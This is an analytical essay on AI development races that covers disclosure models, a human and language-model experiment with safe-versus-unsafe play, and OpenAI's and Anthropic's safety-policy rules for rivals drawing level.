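Emery-Xu and colleagues compare three situations in their model of two states. In one, neither state knows any capability, even its own. In another, each knows only its own, and in the third, both capabilities are public. As in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a state's performance is its capability minus its safety, and the winner's safety level, between 0 and 1, is the chance that its technology works without a disaster. A parameter m, which they call decisiveness, determines how much a lead in performance matters:

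chance of winning = 1/(1 + exp(−m × performance lead)).

If two states are equally capable and one gives up all safety while the other gives up none, the reckless one wins 88% of the time at m = 2 and more than 99% of the time at m = 5.

It is always at least as safe for states to know nothing about anyone's capability as for each to know only its own. A state that knows nothing can't tell whether it needs to reduce safety to keep up. Once states know their own capability, weak ones learn that they are probably behind and reduce safety to compensate, while strong ones can take more precautions.

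When capabilities are public, the gap between them determines what both states do. The results below give the chance of disaster, calculated from the model's payoffs with enmity at 0.9. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main chart for this enmity, capabilities range from 0 to 1.44, so a gap of 1 is wide.

| Capability gap | Leader's safety (m = 5) | Laggard's safety (m = 5) | Disaster, m = 2 | Disaster, m = 5 | Disaster, m = 10 |
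|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0% | 56% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.36 | 5% | 41% | 53% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 5% | 10% | 9% |

When two states are level, cutting safety a little greatly raises a state's chance of winning, provided that performance matters enough. If both can see that they are level, both cut safety. When the gap is wide, the leader is likely to win anyway and can be fully safe.

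Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the benefit of openness partly to discouraging weak states from competing. In these results, the leader accounts for nearly all of that benefit. The laggard at m = 5 is less careful when it is far behind than when it is level, but it wins only 16% of the time. Its lack of care would matter more if the loser's system could also cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that a race becomes more dangerous the more the eventual loser contributes to the risk, whatever the states know. If winner and loser contribute equally, states that know no capabilities choose only 55% as much safety at this level of enmity, unless they had safety to spare.

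Whether openness is safer on average depends on how often it reveals a close race and how much damage that does. In the main chart, public capabilities are safer than private ones when m is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. Decisiveness can also change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the American and British governments had a much better idea of what more effort would achieve, and the race became more secretive and less careful. Openness may therefore be safest early on, when nobody knows which research will pay off.

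Emery-Xu and colleagues sort four historical cases by the size of the gap and by what states knew.

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Private capabilities | South African nuclear programme: low risk | Intercontinental missile race: high risk |
| Public capabilities | Space race: high risk | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

South Africa assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and had built five more by 1990, but it kept them hidden and did not provoke an arms race. Argentina and Brazil could also have built nuclear weapons, but under the treaty they could see how far behind they were, and they stayed out of an arms race.

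The cases illustrate the model but don't test it, because Emery-Xu and colleagues picked them to fit its four cells. The missile race fits least well. The United States was actually ahead, and Khrushchev's boasts helped to mislead it, so the case is a better illustration of false claims than of silence. The authors suggest that the Soviet Union might have prevented the build-up by credibly revealing its true capabilities. But that would have meant admitting weakness, and the boasts were meant to frighten the United States into concessions.

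The model fixes what each developer knows, whereas a real developer can choose what to reveal after seeing its own results. A developer with a large lead might prove it, while one with a small lead might say nothing. Rivals could then take silence as a sign that the race is close, and secrecy would lose some of its calming effect.

### Progress and conduct are different signals

A developer that wants to calm a rival therefore has to choose carefully what to disclose, because the information could make the rival either hurry or stop. Suppose that two developers are equally advanced but neither is sure of it. If one publishes its test results, the rival learns that it could win the race by sacrificing a little safety. If the developer instead proves that it has stopped for good, a rational rival in *Racing to Ruin* stops too once the danger outweighs the gain from going on alone.

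When the leader is far ahead, the effects may be reversed. Evidence of a wide gap lets the leader be careful without much fear of losing. But if the laggard learns that the leader has stopped, it will expect the gap to close soon and might rejoin a contest it had given up. This is an inference from combining the two models, neither of which includes both kinds of news. It suggests that a leader should be cautious about announcing a halt and its latest test scores in the same statement. External evaluators working inside companies could in principle confirm the halt and keep the scores confidential.

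A bare promise to stop would convince a rival no better than the laggard's promise of caution at a tie. An irreversible stop is a signal that a developer with no intention of stopping would never send, and in the model it removes all of the rival's doubts. But the developer has to stop while it still doubts the rival, and it can't resume if those doubts turn out to be justified.

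## What people and language models do when they lead, trail or tie

A leader that can't bind its rival or read its intentions must guess how the rival will behave when the two are tied. Theory often allows more than one answer, so it helps to see what people do in a similar position. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han had pairs of strangers play a simple race online, each in the role of a company seeking technological supremacy. A follow-up study had language models play the same game.

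### The rules and what they reward

In every round, both players choose at the same time between Safe development, which moves them forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moves them 1.5 steps. They also earn experimental currency, with 100 units worth £2. If both choose Safe, each earns 1 unit, and if both choose Unsafe, each earns 2. If their choices differ, the Unsafe player earns 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. After each round, they see both players' moves, progress, earnings and risk.

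The race lasts at least five rounds. From the fifth on, each round has a 20% chance of being the last, so the average length is nine rounds, though the instructions mistakenly gave the average as ten. Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 units, and tied players get 50 each. Only a player who wins or ties can then suffer a setback, which means losing everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback is the share of that player's moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the treatment.

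Suppose the maximum risk is 60%, the race ends after five rounds, and both players have played Safe for the first four. If both play Safe again, each gets 5 units from the rounds and 50 from the shared prize. If only one plays Unsafe, that player wins by half a step and has 106.4 units, but one Unsafe move in five gives it a 12% risk of a setback, so its expected total is 93.6. The other player gets 4.6.

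The next table shows a player's expected earnings from the whole race for each pair of moves in the last round. In the second and third rows, the player who is ahead played Unsafe in the first round, and all other moves so far have been Safe.

| Position before the last round | Both play Safe | Only this player plays Unsafe | Only the rival plays Unsafe | Both play Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tied | 55.0 | 93.6 | 4.6 | 49.3 |
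| Half a step ahead | 93.6 | 81.9 | 49.3 | 81.6 |
| Half a step behind | 4.6 | 49.3 | 4.2 | 5.6 |

A tied player does better with Unsafe whatever the rival does, so this tie is a prisoner's dilemma. A player who is behind also does better with Unsafe, because only Unsafe gives it a chance of sharing the prize, and it risks nothing if the attempt fails. Only the leader does best by matching its rival. It would have to be about 73% sure that the rival will play Safe before playing Safe itself, and a rival who is behind has an incentive to play Unsafe.

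These sums overstate the temptation, because real players didn't know which round would be the last and a rival could answer an Unsafe move in the next round. If each player makes exactly one Unsafe move in the five rounds, they tie and each expects 49.3 units, compared with 55 if both always play Safe. Fernández Domingos and Han calculate that if players could only choose between always playing Safe and always playing Unsafe, both playing Safe and both playing Unsafe would be equilibria at maximum risks between about 52% and 92%, which would make the whole race an assurance game. But a player who opens with one Unsafe move and then copies the rival can beat someone who always plays Safe. Once the model includes players who respond in this way, always playing Safe is not an equilibrium in any of the three treatments.

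### What the players did

The researchers recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid study participants, and 340 finished. Each received £2 for about 20 minutes and could earn a bonus of up to £5.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main hypotheses before collecting any data, and the results did not support them. They expected players to be more careful at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but Unsafe play was about equally common at both levels. They also expected players' general attitudes to risk to matter. They first measured these attitudes by asking each person to choose one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 units to a coin toss between 2 and 70, but the choice did not predict how people played the race.

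From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, 55.8% when it was 60% and 56.4% when it was 90%. The researchers added the 10% treatment only after seeing that people did not behave as their original model predicted. They also ran the treatments in different periods and with different mixes of people. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group and 23% of the 60% group. In regressions that account for nationality and other personal characteristics, the differences between treatments are no longer statistically clear.

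The game's rules may explain some of this insensitivity to risk. In the five-round example, a single Unsafe move brings a 12% risk of a setback when the maximum is 60% and an 18% risk when it is 90%. A tied player who makes that move against a Safe rival in the last round still expects about 87 units at the higher maximum, well above 55. For someone who plays Unsafe only occasionally, the two treatments therefore differ much less than the 60% and 90% maximums suggest.

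The finding in the paper's title comes from exploratory analyses, which the researchers ran after the planned tests found no effect. The clearest pattern was that players responded to each other. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high after a rival's Unsafe move as after a Safe one. A player with a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe after a rival's Safe move would have about a 70% chance after an Unsafe one. Players who began with an Unsafe move also tended to play Unsafe more often later, though this link was weaker.

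The estimated size of the response depends on the statistical method. For a player whose own last move was Safe, the main analysis puts the odds of playing Unsafe about 1.8 times as high after a rival's Unsafe move as after a Safe one. The regression planned in advance, which allows for some pairs playing Unsafe more often than others, gives a ratio of about 1.3 and narrowly misses statistical significance. Both estimates are associations, because each move also reflects what happened earlier in the race.

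The evidence on race position is weaker than the title implies. When both players had just played Safe, each extra step of lead was associated with about 26% lower odds of an Unsafe move. This result is barely significant at the 5% level (p = 0.048), and it is not significant (p = 0.113) if the regression leaves out the player's first move. But after playing Unsafe themselves, players who were further ahead were somewhat more likely to play Unsafe again. A simpler regression, which assumes position has the same effect whatever the previous moves were, finds no sign that leaders are safer.

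Part of the difficulty is that players created their own positions. Unsafe moves produce leads, so reckless players are more likely to be ahead, and winners played Unsafe more often than losers. *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025) avoided this problem by assigning the starting positions in a laboratory race to make an invention. Tied players put in the most effort on average, followed by leaders and then laggards. But *Racing with uncertainty* (Zizzo, 2002), an earlier patent-race experiment, found that leaders invested no more than laggards who were not far behind. These experiments suggest that a tie can make people compete harder, but neither measured safety, and people who invest more are not necessarily more reckless.

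### Ties and the response to a careful rival

A leader deciding whether to wait would most like to know how people behave once a rival has caught up, but the paper's text and tables give no separate rate of Unsafe play for tied players. The regressions treat a tie as one point on a scale from far behind to far ahead, so they can't show whether being exactly level has its own effect.

The rules also make catching up look reckless, because the gap narrows only when the laggard plays Unsafe and the leader plays Safe. A leader that loses its lead has therefore just seen its rival take a risk. Judging by how players usually respond, this should make the former leader more likely to play Unsafe at the tie. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by contrast, a laggard can catch up by understanding the technology better, and in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* its progress adds no danger while it is behind.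 The experiment is therefore probably more pessimistic about new ties than either model would be.

The human players in general played safer after a rival's Safe move, so it seems that leaders did too. The estimated response was slightly stronger for players who were further ahead and had just played Safe, but the difference was well within the margin of error.

*The Evolution of Cooperation in Patent Races* (Silipo, 2005) gives some indirect support to the idea that cooperation is easier when rivals are close. In its model of joint research, firms never cooperate once the leader is more than one step ahead. Results from 86 experimental races supported the theory, though less clearly than the model predicts. This fits the leader in the pacing model who slows down for a close rival and races when the gap is wide.

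### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) used the same rules for races in which language models played against copies of themselves. Five of the seven models in the main comparison were small, fast versions, although the paper's subtitle uses the word "frontier". The other two were Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

Over the first five rounds, people played Unsafe 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano and between 73% and 83% for the three Gemini models. The next table shows how the rate changed with the maximum risk. The table's human figures start from the second round, and its prediction comes from Fernández Domingos and Han's evolutionary model, in which players gradually copy more successful strategies.

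| | Maximum risk 90% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 56.4% | 55.8% | 64.0% |
| Evolutionary prediction | 1.9% | 98.0% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5-nano | 14.5% | 15.1% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 56.7% | 49.6% | 57.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 53.9% | 72.3% | 100.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 62.6% | 70.8% | 83.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 69.9% | 80.1% | 100.0% |

Claude Opus 5 came closest to the sharp switch the theory predicts, playing Unsafe almost always at the lowest maximum and almost never at the highest. People's behavior was far from this pattern. Fernández Domingos and Han can make their model fit people better, but only by assuming that success has very little influence on which strategies spread and that random variation is common.

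The models also played far more uniformly than people. Pham and colleagues sorted the first five rounds into eleven common patterns, and people used all of them. All of Claude Opus 5's races and 93% of Claude Sonnet 5's fell into just two patterns, both beginning with two Safe moves. GPT-5.4-nano had nearly the same average as people, but more than half of its races fitted none of the eleven patterns.

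To see which factors were associated with each group's choices, Pham and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict the next move. The rival's last move carried 48% of the weight in the predictions for people and 51% for Claude Sonnet 5. For GPT-5-nano it carried only 4%, while the gap between the players carried 44%. But the predictions for people were only slightly better than guessing, with a balanced accuracy of 54% compared with 50% for chance.

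A model playing against a copy of itself can also appear to reciprocate. The rival's last move seemed to matter for Claude Opus 5 too, but both copies were reacting to the same risk level. These races can't show how Opus 5 would treat a rival with a different policy, and a real leader can't be sure its rival shares its policy.

Only GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano played races with three to five players. GPT-5-nano played Unsafe in 16.2% of moves with three players, 26.8% with four and 21.9% with five. GPT-5.4-nano played Unsafe in 83% to 87% of moves, regardless of the number of players. Adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions, so GPT-5-nano's increase may have had little to do with extra competition.

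In these larger races, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe in 19.7% of moves when first and 33.1% when last. For GPT-5.4-nano, the figures were 83.6% and 86.5%. "First" includes players tied for the lead, so these results also don't separate ties from leads. GPT-5-nano's pattern reversed when the instructions gave it a strong taste for risk. It then played Unsafe in 63.2% of moves when first and 50.2% when last, perhaps because its earlier Unsafe moves had put it in front.

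Instructions about character affected the models' play much more than their position in the race did. Assigning a model the highest of six appetites for risk, rather than the lowest, raised its Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. If a developer ever let a language model make such decisions, a rival might predict them better from the model's instructions than from the developer's place in the race.

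It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues report a full comprehension test only for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model outside the main seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and calculated expected earnings correctly only 17% of the time. Pham and colleagues call their findings exploratory. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) explains that this kind of research needs caution because, when the experiment is itself the evaluation, there is no separate test set to hold back as a check on the results.

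### How much a leader can infer

People played Safe in about 42% of their moves from the second round on. A leader that expected its rival to behave like a typical participant would fall far short of the 94% confidence in caution it needed in the worked example from *Safety Not Guaranteed*, but would exceed the 15% needed in one example from the pacing model. These comparisons are loose because a Safe move in a small online game differs from restraint at a tie between AI developers.

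The experiments also leave out most of what could change the leader's expectations. Players could not exchange messages before or during the race, make promises or make binding commitments. They could not hold back, since even a Safe move advanced them a full step, and they had no weaker version of the technology to deploy at a tie. During the race, no one measured what players expected. Fernández Domingos and Han asked people afterwards whether they had expected their competitor to play Safe or Unsafe, but did not analyse the answers in the paper.

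Some evidence suggests that messages between rivals could matter. *Leadership and Communication in a Group Contest* describes an experiment in which groups competing for a prize tended to invest more once they had leaders, except when the leaders of rival groups could communicate. But these leaders were heads of groups, not players with an advantage, and lower investment is not the same as greater safety. A closer test would give one player a lead, let the other promise caution, and measure whether the leader waited and whether the other player kept its promise once they were tied.

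The risk in the AI-race game was also private. A reckless winner could lose its own earnings but could not harm its rival, so the game can't test the theoretical prediction that a desperate laggard will gamble with a disaster that both would suffer. Staying behind protected a player in the game, whereas a developer usually can't escape a catastrophe by coming second. When the maximum risk was 90%, a player facing an opponent who always chose Unsafe could expect 16.6 units from an average race by opening with Safe and then copying the opponent's moves, but only 6.8 by playing Unsafe from the start and so tying.

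The stakes were also unlike a company's. The race prize was worth £2, and a player who suffered a setback still kept the £2 participation fee. This could bias the results in either direction. People might be more careful if they could lose something important, but a prize large enough to transform a company would also increase the temptation to take risks. Companies have boards, investors and regulators, and they expect to meet the same rivals again, whereas these players were anonymous and met for one race.

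The tendency to copy a rival's last move is the finding most likely to carry over to AI developers, since Fernández Domingos and Han note that similar behaviour is common in repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments. But their players saw every move as soon as the round ended. An AI developer may not learn for months that a rival has been careful, and it can't reciprocate until it does.

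## Company rules for when a rival draws level or deploys first

AI companies can use their published safety policies to tell each other how they would behave at a tie, which players in the race experiments had no way to do. OpenAI and Anthropic have written rules for what they will do if a rival comes close to a dangerous capability or deploys it without adequate safeguards. These rules are the closest thing a leader deciding whether to wait has to a rival's announced plan for the tie. Their value depends on what triggers each rule, who decides that the trigger has occurred, and what the company would lose by breaking the rule.

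### OpenAI's promise to stop and assist

OpenAI's 2018 Charter says that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. Case-by-case agreements would set the details, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

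This is a laggard's promise never to draw level with the leader. A leader that believed the promise could wait without expecting any loss. In the worked example from *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a leader whose rival has stopped for good is certain to make its system safe first, so its expected loss from waiting is zero.

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* later cited the promise as evidence of good incentives, alongside a cap that the company then had on its shareholders' returns. The cap complements the promise because investors with limited returns have less to lose if their company steps aside.

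A leader would still have had trouble relying on the promise. OpenAI would decide whether the leader's project was safety-conscious, and it would have to estimate the project's odds of success without seeing its research. The Charter names no outside judge and no penalty for breaking the promise. The suggested trigger also works badly for a leader that holds back, because a long pause lowers its chance of success within two years. If that chance fell below one half, OpenAI could consider itself free to compete again when the leader most needed it to stay out.

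In April 2026, OpenAI published new principles that no longer include the Charter's promise to step aside for another project, as Euronews (2026) reported. Sam Altman had written that month that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that makes people do crazy things, and that the remedy is to share the technology broadly so that nobody holds the ring. Stepping aside for a single project fits poorly with that aim. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* also notes a shift of emphasis from the Charter towards economic benefits. But OpenAI still had the Charter on its website in June 2026, so the promise's status is unclear, and a leading developer would be unwise to wait because it expects OpenAI to keep it.

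### OpenAI's rule for a careless rival

OpenAI's second rule concerns a rival that has gone ahead without enough protection. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before deployment. One that reaches Critical also needs them during development, and OpenAI says it will halt further development until it has specified those safeguards.

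The framework then allows for an exception. If another developer develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done, and it accepts three further conditions:

- The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change.
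- OpenAI's safeguards must remain more protective than the rival's, and it must share information to support that claim.

OpenAI's summary, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, says the company may adjust its safety requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Under the full framework, a rival could trigger this just by developing such a system, although that would be harder to confirm from outside.

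The condition on overall risk narrows the exception, which makes most sense for misuse. If criminals can already use a rival's unprotected system to find software flaws, tight restrictions on an equally capable OpenAI system may prevent little additional harm. That reasoning fails when the danger is that a system escapes its developer's control. Suppose a rival's system has a 10% chance of causing a disaster by itself, and weaker safeguards at OpenAI would add a separate 5% chance. The total chance of disaster would rise to 14.5%, so the rival's carelessness would not justify weakening OpenAI's safeguards.

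OpenAI would make the decision itself. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the process. Rivals could also influence how much protection OpenAI considers sufficient without OpenAI ever invoking the exception, because the advisory group considers the baseline risk from other companies' deployments when it judges a model's safeguards. The framework does not require a public acknowledgement at that step.

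OpenAI's summary says that it "may adjust" its requirements. That sentence drew criticism when it appeared, and Fortune's (2025) report on the criticism named Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute. On a plain reading, OpenAI promises not to relax its safeguards first but warns that it may relax them after a rival does. That warning could deter a rival that hopes to gain by weakening its own safeguards, but only if OpenAI's response could still affect the outcome. In Tan's model, the first deployment ends the race, so the response would come too late.

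The exception comes from version 2 of the framework (April 2025), which OpenAI is replacing. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported the rewrite in August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classed a model as Critical in cybersecurity for the first time and still linked to the 2025 update. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described new safety reviews at each stage of a model's development, involving the same advisory group and board committee. OpenAI does not appear to have published a successor by December, so version 2 is still the best guide for a rival, though that may soon change.

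### Anthropic's pledge to pause

The main promise in Anthropic's original rule did not mention rivals. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work falls behind. A rival that took this literally would have expected Anthropic to be careful when the two were level, whatever anyone else did.

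The literal reading overstated how binding the policy was. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, who pushed for the later change, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company could always revise the policy. Earlier versions also warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers were not keeping similar ones. Karnofsky concedes that readers could easily think Anthropic was binding itself "to the mast", and he holds Anthropic responsible for that impression.

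Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, 2026, replaced the pledge. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from more demanding measures that the company recommends for the whole industry. The policy says that Anthropic "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. The overall danger depends on every developer, so one company's restraint can't control it. If Anthropic paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic says in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for. Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model gives Anthropic's argument some support, because in the model a tied firm that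 slows down alone does not initially reduce the danger. By contrast, *Against racing to AGI* argues that a country's restraint makes its opponents less likely to race.

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports a second reason. If Anthropic concluded that a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, the old policy could require very costly safeguards or a pause, so the company had an incentive not to reach that conclusion. An unconditional promise can therefore make the person who decides whether its conditions have been met less honest about that decision.

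The change hurt Anthropic's credibility. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the company abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. His complaint matters to a rival whatever it thinks of the new rules, because a company that has rewritten one demanding promise before having to keep it may do so again.

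### What Anthropic promises in different positions

An appendix to the new policy lists three situations in which rivals affect Anthropic's obligations. The first two apply to "highly capable" models, broadly meaning those that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost or that come with a dramatic acceleration of AI progress.

If Anthropic has or is about to have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it must have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment as needed until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead, so a rival's progress can end the delay.

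Anthropic also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, can make a strong argument for safety. The delay would last until Anthropic's own protections are at least as good as theirs. In the third situation, a competitor has a clearly better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but does not promise to delay.

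The table applies the two promises of delay to a highly capable model.

| Anthropic's position | Strong evidence that all relevant rivals are careful | At least one rival careless, or too little evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Clear and significant lead | Delay until it can show that risk is contained, or the lead has gone | The same |
| Close race, tie or behind | Delay until its protections match or exceed its rivals' | No promise to delay |

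The bottom right cell is the tie that worries the leader in the race models. Anthropic may still show restraint there, since it says it would strongly consider a pause even in cases the appendix doesn't cover, and its plans for its own safeguards do not depend on rivals. Anthropic (2026) adds on its policy page that it remains free to pause in any circumstances, but this gives a rival much less to rely on than an obligation to pause would.

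Anthropic promises to wait only while it has a significant lead. This conflicts with the pacing model, in which a larger lead makes the leader less willing to slow down, but it is sensible if the purpose of waiting is to finish the safety work first, as in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. The laggard cannot tell from the promise whether Anthropic will still be careful once the gap has closed, unless the laggard can show that it and every other relevant developer are careful too.

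That last condition gives each developer a veto. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the blog Tech Trenches, dismisses an earlier Anthropic pledge that depended on every rival slowing down. It says the pledge "never has to be kept", because at least one rival will never slow down. The same objection applies to the promise for careful rivals, since strong evidence about four companies is not enough if a fifth is secretive.

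The promise requires clear evidence that no competitor is close, so rivals' secrecy can end it even if Anthropic is ahead. A competitor that is behind and wants Anthropic to wait therefore has a reason to reveal how far behind it is. Anthropic hopes for something like this, saying its promises may help avoid a race to the bottom if other developers also invest in demonstrations of safety that outsiders can understand.

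### Who decides that the trigger has arrived

Anthropic's changes to its own threshold in 2026 show how much judgement these rules leave to the company. One way to meet the threshold is for AI to double the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much as two would have before. Anthropic clarified this definition in April, then revised it again in July to exclude steady or slowing progress, even if progress would have been much slower without AI.

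According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration below a factor of two. METR, the outside evaluator, calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the unredacted report. It thought the threshold might have been crossed by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned against that view. On November 10, Anthropic told investors in a regulatory filing that it had determined the threshold was met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had stated in its document on its newest released model that the model itself did not meet the threshold.

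Observers with good access also disagreed about what the evidence meant. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes a comment by Ajeya Cotra of METR that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already. A rival without that access could hardly judge the evidence better. Anthropic withheld some of it, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish explained that publishing the causes of the speedup could show others how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The information rivals would need to check the trigger may therefore also help them catch up.

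The November determination brings Anthropic closer to having to keep its promise to wait when it has a lead, because that promise also covers a highly capable model that Anthropic will imminently develop. Anthropic did not specify in the filing which future models it meant or when they would arrive. For the promise to apply, Anthropic would also need clear evidence that no competitor was close. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei has said only a few months often separate the leading American companies. The appendix does not define "soon" or a "significant lead" in months. Anthropic could reasonably conclude that it does not have a significant lead, and it has a motive to do so because it would otherwise have to delay. Under the new policy, the perverse incentive that GovAI describes therefore affects how Anthropic judges the size of its lead rather than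 how it judges a model's danger.

People outside the executive team can check parts of the process. External experts review some risk reports, a third party reviews compliance with the main procedures about once a year, and staff can report suspected breaches. But the annual review doesn't cover whether a decision was wise, and Anthropic's own Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy. The board can change the policy after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must publish a change by the day it takes effect, so rivals may get no warning. Version 3.4, effective July 8, 2026, appears to be in force in December, since Zinner found nothing on the policy page in November that was newer than the August risk report.

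Breaking one of these rules would mainly damage a company's reputation. OpenAI and Anthropic both cover their legal obligations in separate documents, and OpenAI says its main framework includes practices that go beyond the law. Investors could add some pressure. Tech Trenches notes that a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so Anthropic risks more by making a claim in its filing than in a blog post. However, Anthropic only states a belief about its progress in the filing and does not commit to wait.

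### How other companies bring in their rivals

A year earlier, Google DeepMind took a position close to Anthropic's. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it described some protections as recommendations for the whole industry and said that whether it adopted them might depend on whether others did. Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from the same month, depended on rivals less directly. Meta said it would stop developing a model that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe if it could not reduce the risk. If a rival had already released an equally dangerous system, Meta could argue that its own model no longer did so "uniquely". Later versions may differ, but neither of these texts would have given a leader firm grounds to expect caution once a rival drew level.

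### Escape clauses as reassurance or warning

A clause that releases a company from restraint when a rival is careless may make the rest of its promise more believable, since few people would believe a promise to stay behind a reckless rival indefinitely. The clause may also lead rivals to expect that the company's restraint will not last.

The two payoff tables from the RAND model help separate these readings. Suppose a developer promises to be careful, but its rival suspects it will accelerate whatever happens. The promise can be unconditional, meaning the developer will be careful whatever the rival does, or conditional, meaning it will watch what the rival does and then do the same. The next table, calculated from those payoffs, gives the lowest probability that the promise is sincere at which the rival's best choice is to be careful.

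| | Unconditional promise | Conditional promise |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (shared cost of 1) | No probability is high enough | 67% |
| Assurance game (shared cost of 3) | 67% | 40% |

The conditional promise works better in both games because the rival can no longer gain by accelerating against a careful opponent. In the dilemma, accelerating would bring the rival 5 instead of 7, less than the 6 it gets if both are careful. With these payoffs, an escape clause can make a rival more careful even if the rival doubts the promise.

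But this requires the developer to keep its word when the rival is careful. It will want to in an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma it would gain by breaking its promise, so it needs some other reason to keep it.

The developer must also see the rival's choice before making its own. If it sometimes mistakes a careful rival for a reckless one, the rival has less reason to be careful. In the dilemma, even a fully trusted conditional promise fails once the chance of such a mistake exceeds one third.

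OpenAI and Anthropic have opposite defaults when they can't tell how careful their rivals have been. OpenAI keeps its safeguards in place unless it can confirm that a rival has been careless. Anthropic's promise to delay in a close race applies only if it has strong evidence that all relevant rivals have been careful. The comparison favours OpenAI's wording because it preserves restraint when the evidence is unclear, though OpenAI is rewriting it and the two rules cover different things. OpenAI's rule is mostly about safeguards, while Anthropic's can require it to stop development altogether.

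The gloomier reading is more plausible when there are several rivals. If none of three rivals will stay careful unless all of them do, and their choices are independent, the leader must be about 98% confident in each to reach the 94% confidence it needed in the worked example from *Safety Not Guaranteed*. The companies' conditional promises are then only as dependable as the least dependable company, and the policies include no way to restore them after one company drops out.

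Anthropic's history suggests that an unconditional promise would not solve this, because the company abandoned its own before the situation it feared had arisen. A rival that had relied on that pledge would have been worse off than one that had read the new version, which describes when the restraint may end. The conditional rules are more believable for that reason, but their triggers depend on private judgements, so they do little to give a leader the confidence it may need. Both companies delayed some work in late 2026, and a rival may learn more from a company's behaviour than from its rules.

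The final table compares the rules. All of them leave the judgement to the company that made the promise, and breaking any of them would mainly damage its reputation.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Trigger | What a rival can expect at a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | Missing from the April 2026 principles | A safety-conscious project is close to AGI first | OpenAI stops before a tie, if the promise still holds |
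| OpenAI's exception for careless rivals | Apparently in force, but under revision | OpenAI confirms that a rival has developed or released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | Caution at first, then possibly weaker safeguards, but still stronger than the rival's |
| Anthropic's original pledge | Replaced in February 2026 | Anthropic's safety work falls behind its models | A pause whatever rivals do, unless Anthropic revised the policy |
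| Anthropic's rule for a clear lead | In force | Anthropic alone has, or will soon have, a highly capable model | The promise ends before the tie |
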